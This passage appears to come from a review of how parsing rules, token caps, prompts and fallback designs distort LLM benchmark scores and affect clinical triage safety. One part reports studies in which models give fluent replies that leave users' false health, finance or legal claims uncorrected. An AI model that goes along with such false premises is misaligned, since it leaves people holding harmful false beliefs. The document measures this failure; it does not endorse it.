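Primus-Merged often gives the right letter and then continues in prose, which exact match rejects. Foundation-Sec scores 68 points higher than RedSage-Qwen3 under exact match but 7 points lower under prefix match, so the matching rule changes which of the two a buyer would prefer. Four of the ten models gain more than 20 points from prefix matching, and the other six gain at most 2.

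Other choices in the test set-up have effects just as large.

| Benchmark and model | Original setting | Score | Changed setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench, Gemma 4 | Unreadable replies excluded | 100.0% | Unreadable replies counted as wrong | 0.2% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 35B | Reply stops at the first line break | 0.0% | Reply runs to its end | 85.9% |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Cap of five tokens | 0.3% | Cap of 16 tokens | 81.4% |
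| CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | Most probable token every time | 17.2% | Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 | 57.2% |

Gemma's 100% score on matching software flaws to standard categories is based on two readable replies out of 1,000, both correct. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with a standard set-up, Gemma scored 70.9%, so neither figure in the table was a good guide to its skill.

The hosting service rejected every request to GPT-5.4 because it required a token cap of at least 16. The model's 0.3% comes from answer letters that the parser occasionally found in the error messages.

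CyberMetric's prompt also has a fault that no parser can repair. It tells the model to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma 4 copied the X literally on 404 of 500 questions, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490. Both models gave valid answers once the team removed the placeholder.

Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, generation settings and scoring across the benchmarks and collected new replies to measure the combined effect on rankings. Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. This is good evidence that rankings depend on the test set-up, but it does not show how much of the movement comes from the parser.

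The largest reordering was on MMLU-CS, a computer security test, where all four specialised models fell by three to seven places. The test has only 100 questions, and the standardised scores lie between 74% and 90%, so a few answers can move a model several places. When the team resampled the questions, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. The team did not repeat the runs that generated the replies, so variation between runs remains unmeasured.

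The standardised scores depend on the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which is itself one of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded nearly all the replies from the other nine models and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts, so a serious bias in their scores is unlikely.

### Strict and tolerant parsing

The best argument for a strict parser is that other software may require exact field names. An alert system that reads only "THREAT_TYPE" would have received no threat type for any of Garware and Zisad's 50 logs. For that system, 0% is the correct score, and testing with a tolerant parser would hide a fault that stops every alert.

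A developer can't tell from a single strict score whether to correct a field name or retrain the model. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks is designed to test format compliance, yet a strict parser penalises models for formatting errors. Their software scores the meaning of each reply and reports the share of invalid replies separately.

Reporting format compliance and detection skill as separate numbers addresses both concerns. Compliance is the share of replies that the intended software can read, and skill is the accuracy when a tolerant parser or a judge reads them. For threat types, TinyLlama has 0% compliance and 76% skill, so the developer should fix the field name before retraining the model. Someone still has to check a sample of the tolerant parser's decisions by hand.

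A developer about to deploy the system also needs to know what share of replies are both readable by the software and correct. The separate shares of readable and correct replies only narrow this to a range. If the software can read 80% of the replies and 76% of all replies are correct, between 56% and 76% are both. The tester can get the exact figure by running the intended software's parser on the stored replies.

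## Clinical and other high-risk uses

SemEval-2024 Task 2 was a competition in reading clinical trial reports. Each system received part of one or two reports and a statement about them, and had to label the statement "entailment" if the evidence supported it or "contradiction" if it conflicted with the evidence. A team from Edinburgh tried several open models, and one of them scored zero on every measure because it returned empty text.

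### An empty answer about a clinical trial

Gema, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, asked MistralLite-7B for a one-word answer and allowed it eight tokens. Their parser was tolerant, taking whichever label came last in the reply, but it found no label because the model returned an empty string. The eight-token limit probably didn't cause this, since the model also returned nothing when the team asked it to think step by step and allowed 100 tokens.

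Gema and colleagues infer that the model did not understand the instruction. The prompt printed in their paper has no chat-template markers, so a missing template is another possible cause. They report no test that distinguishes between these explanations.

One worked example in the prompt was enough to get readable answers. The competition scored the answers on F1, faithfulness and consistency. Faithfulness was measured on statements that the organisers had edited to change their meaning, and consistency on statements they had edited without changing the meaning.

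| Model and set-up | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MistralLite-7B, no examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MistralLite-7B, one example | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| MistralLite-7B, two examples | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MistralLite-7B, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

With two evenly balanced labels, random guessing would score about 0.5 on each measure. After the single example was added, the model therefore went from giving no answers to giving answers about as reliable as random guesses.

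The examples in the table were the training items most similar to the statement in question. When the team used one random example instead, F1 rose to 0.66, MistralLite's highest score without fine-tuning, but faithfulness fell to 0.015. On a balanced set, a program that always answered "entailment" would score 0.67 on F1 and, because it would never change its answer, zero on faithfulness. MistralLite was probably giving one answer nearly every time, and a tester who looked only at F1 would have picked that prompt.

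MistralLite had the highest average score of the five fine-tuned models, so its score of zero before fine-tuning was a poor guide to what it could learn to do.

### Newer models, open and hosted

In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) put 400 questions about health, finance and law to six models. Each prompt presents a false claim as common knowledge, for example that drinking milk protects against prostate cancer, and then asks a related question. GPT-5-mini judges a reply correct if its reader would realise that the claim is false. A separate screen catches unusable replies, which included empty replies, repeated questions and stray instructions such as "Please write in English language."

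The published percentages convert to these counts.

| Model | Corrected the claim | Left the claim standing | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 264 | 59 | 77 |
| Qwen3-30B | 303 | 57 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 291 | 15 | 94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 288 | 105 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 288 | 109 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 359 | 41 | 0 |

Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b corrected almost the same number of claims, but Qwen3-Next-80B failed by giving empty replies, while gpt-oss-120b gave 109 fluent replies that left a false belief in place. A patient who gets an empty reply knows that something went wrong and can ask elsewhere, but a fluent reply gives no such warning.

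In the paper's abstract, Qwen3-Next-80B is the most accurate model, at 94.7%, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.4%. Those figures exclude every question on which any of the six models gave an unusable reply. If unusable replies are counted as wrong, GPT-5 leads by 90.2% to 73.3%. Excluding the same questions for every model keeps the comparison even, but it removed only 30 of the 100 finance questions and 105 of the 200 health questions, so the health score would be of little use to a hospital.

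Szelestey and colleagues suspect that safety training caused many of the failures, since the models often failed on questions about pregnancy, mental health and police powers. They attribute the stray instructions to a mismatch in chat format, but they tested neither explanation. Open weights can't be the whole cause, because the two gpt-oss models gave only ten unusable replies between them. Small size can't be either, because the 80B Qwen model did worse than the 4B one.

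Hosted models also give answers that software can't read. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten models on risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. Each of the 626 assessments needs 22 coded answers in strict JSON. The team's software retried malformed replies and left out any it still couldn't read.

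Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 72 assessments, more than any open model. Baichuan M3, an open medical model, lost 56, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost eight. GPT 5.1 and the open models DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B lost none.

The missing assessments affect the paper's main result, the share of assessments in which a model's answers follow the experts' rules from start to finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 45.1% (250 of 554 assessments), followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 38.4% (240 of 625). Measured against all 626 assessments, the scores are 39.9% and 38.3%, so most of the lead disappears. The parser could read all 626 of Llama 3.3 70B's assessments, but none followed the rules throughout.

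Reasoning before answering can make models produce more invalid outputs. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) asked models whether claims containing numbers were true, given a page of evidence. The open models Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-R1 32B gave no invalid outputs when they answered directly. In thinking mode, where the model first writes out its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.98% invalid outputs without examples and 1.12% with two. Qwen3's rate fell from 2.52% without examples to 0.33% with two. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model, gave 3.29% invalid outputs in thinking mode without examples and almost none otherwise.

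Aarnes and Setty don't say what the invalid outputs contained. Some may have been repetitive loops, but this is a guess based on a sample reply that did reach a verdict. In that reply, on a claim about veterans losing health insurance, Qwen3 wrote nearly 7,000 tokens of reasoning and repeated the figure from the evidence 198 times.

Rates of invalid output also vary by model in studies with patient data. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* reports tests on hospital records in which Llama-3.1-8B had JSON error rates of 84.0% to 99.6%, depending on the task, and the researchers dropped it from the rest of the analysis. Llama-3.3-70B made almost no JSON errors with direct prompts. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, a study of depression screening, a preview version of Gemini gave between 4 and 140 invalid outputs on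 2,186 cases, depending on the prompt. The GPT and Claude models gave one invalid output in total.

| Study | Model | Weights | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szelestey and colleagues | Qwen3-Next-80B | Open | 23.5% |
| Szelestey and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Open | 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, after retries | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 11.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, after retries | DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0% |
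| Aarnes and Setty, no examples | DeepSeek-R1 32B, thinking | Open | 7.0% |
| Aarnes and Setty, no examples | DeepSeek-R1 32B, direct | Open | 0% |
| Depression screening, worst prompt | Gemini preview | Hosted | 6.4% |

The Edinburgh result, in which an open model gave no answers and GPT-4 gave the best ones, no longer describes open and hosted models in general. Small open models still have the highest failure rates, and OpenAI's hosted models gave almost no unusable replies in any of the studies in the table. Among other models, the specific model, its thinking mode and the prompt predict failure better than whether the weights are open.

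### What a deployed system does with an unreadable reply

When a clinic's software can't read the model's reply, it still has to do something with the patient's message.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort 10,000 messages, of which 500 are urgent. To isolate the effect of unreadable replies, assume the model is right whenever the parser can read its answer. The parser fails on 15 of the urgent messages (3%) and 95 of the others (1%).

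| Fallback | Urgent messages in the routine queue | Non-urgent messages in the urgent queue | Messages for staff to sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "not urgent" | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Label "urgent" | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Referral to a person | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| One retry that recovers 60%, then referral | 0 | 0 | 44 |

If unreadable replies default to "not urgent", the system sorts 9,985 of the 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 99.85%. That total includes 95 non-urgent messages that received unreadable replies. Fifteen people who need urgent help are placed in the routine queue, and unless the software logs its fallbacks, nobody can tell that the model never assessed them.

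A default label is appealing because it keeps the system running at no cost. If a developer must have one, "urgent" is the safer choice here, because the downside is 95 extra messages in the urgent queue. That number rises with the failure rate, and staff who keep finding routine messages marked urgent may stop hurrying.

*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a bad default in a prototype that triages patients from descriptions in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. An earlier version used keyword matching whenever no language model was available. In a test, this fallback identified only a small minority of critical cases and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. The exact rates are lost because the developers never saved the script that produced them. They removed the fallback, arguing that nobody would triage a patient whom the system had already triaged.

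Retrying takes little effort and works when the fault is temporary, such as a timeout, but it works less well when the model itself produced the bad reply. *Sino-US-DrugQA*, a test on drug regulation, allowed up to five retries at a temperature of zero, where the same prompt usually produces much the same reply. Huang and colleagues also used a temperature of zero, which may be one reason Gemini 3.1 Pro still had 72 missing assessments after retries.

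A retry is more useful if it changes something. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, a study of the language in patients' notes, Mistral failed to label a small share of sentences, giving two labels for some and declining others because they mentioned a patient's sexual assault. The researchers ran these again with a prompt that stressed a single label in a fixed format. Retrying suits research on wording, but in triage a refusal may be the only sign that a person needs to read the message. A retry can also produce a wrong label. In the clinic example, it produces labels for nine of the 15 urgent messages. If three of those labels are "not urgent", the clinic misses three patients and its log shows no failure for them.

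**Constrained output** prevents most format errors. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a patient describes chest pain and the model gives the first token the following invented probabilities.

| First token | Probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I can't assess this" | 0.90 | Blocked |
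| "routine" | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| "urgent" | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| All others | 0.06 | Blocked |

When the model must choose between two labels, the parse failure rate drops to zero. However, the software can then record "routine" for a message that the model would have declined to assess, and add it to the routine queue. First-token scoring has the same weakness, and here it affects a live system. A third permitted label, such as "unsure", gives the model a way to decline, and the software can pass those messages to staff.

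Constrained decoding need not make answers worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that constrained output is as good as or better than unconstrained output when the prompt and expected format are the same. The method would suit the two models in *IyàwóBench* (2026), a test on fever patients in Nigerian primary care, that never gave the triage label in a form the parser could read, although they wrote detailed clinical reasoning.

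Problems arise when the constraint covers more than the answer. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), two models wrote their reasoning before the answer, so a JSON rule for the whole reply also restricted their reasoning. The researchers added a version in which the model reasons freely and the rule applies only to the answer. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that, with complicated formats, the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reject some formats outright and can lower the share of valid replies. It found these modes effective for simple formats, and a triage label is a very simple format.

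A correctly formatted answer is not evidence that the answer is right. In Aarnes and Setty's tests, Llama 3.2 1B produced no invalid outputs in 6,837 attempts but recognised only about 6% of the false claims. A developer who checked only whether the software could read the replies would have missed this failure.

A developer may not need a model that writes text if the task is to choose from a fixed list. *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data* compared small open language models with BERT-type classifiers. All the models had accuracy between 78% and 81%, but the language models had parsing errors on 0.55% to 7.48% of sentences, while the classifiers had none.

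**Referral to a person** is the safest of the four for a message that may be urgent. The current version of *KinyaMed* works this way. If there is no model, if the model cannot classify the case, or if the request times out, the software displays an instruction for staff to triage the patient by hand and writes nothing to the queue. This design is not yet proven as a service because no model has passed the project's own tests.

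*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) treats unreadable model replies as referrals when it simulates models and staff working together, but excludes them from its safety scores. The highest failure rate was 2.7%, or eight of 300 messages. The scores for under-triage (rating a case as less serious than it is) therefore can't show how many of those eight were emergencies.

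Referral fails when nobody is there to receive the message or when too many messages arrive at once. In the clinic example, staff sort 110 messages by hand. If a software update raised the failure rate to 96%, as Llama-3.1-8B reached on one hospital task, they would have to sort 9,600.

A fallback does not help when the parser finds an answer in a broken reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice to patients, capped replies at 300 tokens and used a program to assign each one a level of urgency. Its developers then searched for replies that seemed cut off and had received too low a level, because the missing text might have changed the result. For example, a reply that covers rest and fluids and stops just before "but call an ambulance if" would look like routine advice.

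### Checks before use

A developer should test the exact system that patients or staff will use, including the model version, chat template, thinking mode, token cap and serving software. A published score for the same model is a weak substitute because results can change with the setup. DeepSeek-R1's failure rate rose from zero to 7% when the mode changed, and gpt-oss-120b's scores differed widely between hosting companies. With open weights, the developer can keep these settings fixed after the test. A hosted model may change without notice, so a developer who uses one needs to repeat the test regularly.

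Evaluations should report a separate failure rate for each level of risk. In the clinic example, the overall rate of 1.1% hides a 3% rate among urgent messages. Such gaps are likely because refusals and empty replies cluster on subjects like assault, pregnancy and mental health. Testers should count every unreadable reply to an urgent message as a miss when testing the model alone, then measure how many of those misses the fallback catches.

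Showing that a system rarely fails on urgent messages takes more of them than most tests contain. If a system fails on 1% of urgent messages, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is under 1% therefore needs about 300 urgent messages without a failure. If one message in 20 is urgent, as in the example, a random sample would need about 6,000 messages to include that many, so collecting urgent messages separately is quicker.

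The reasons for failure matter as well as the number of failures. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 12B gave the most invalid responses. Most of these were variations on the permitted codes, and better instructions or a constraint on the output might correct them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the gpt-oss models gave an invalid response, they most often returned no value, and many of those replies included an explanation that the record held too little information. Forcing a code when the record holds too little information would put a guess into a patient's cancer record.

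The developer should also write down how the software handles an unreadable reply, then test that handling with an empty string, a reply stuck in a loop, a refusal and a reply cut off halfway. For each one, the tester checks which queue the message reaches and whether the log records a failure. Once the system is in use, an alarm on the failure rate can warn staff before they have more referrals than they can read.
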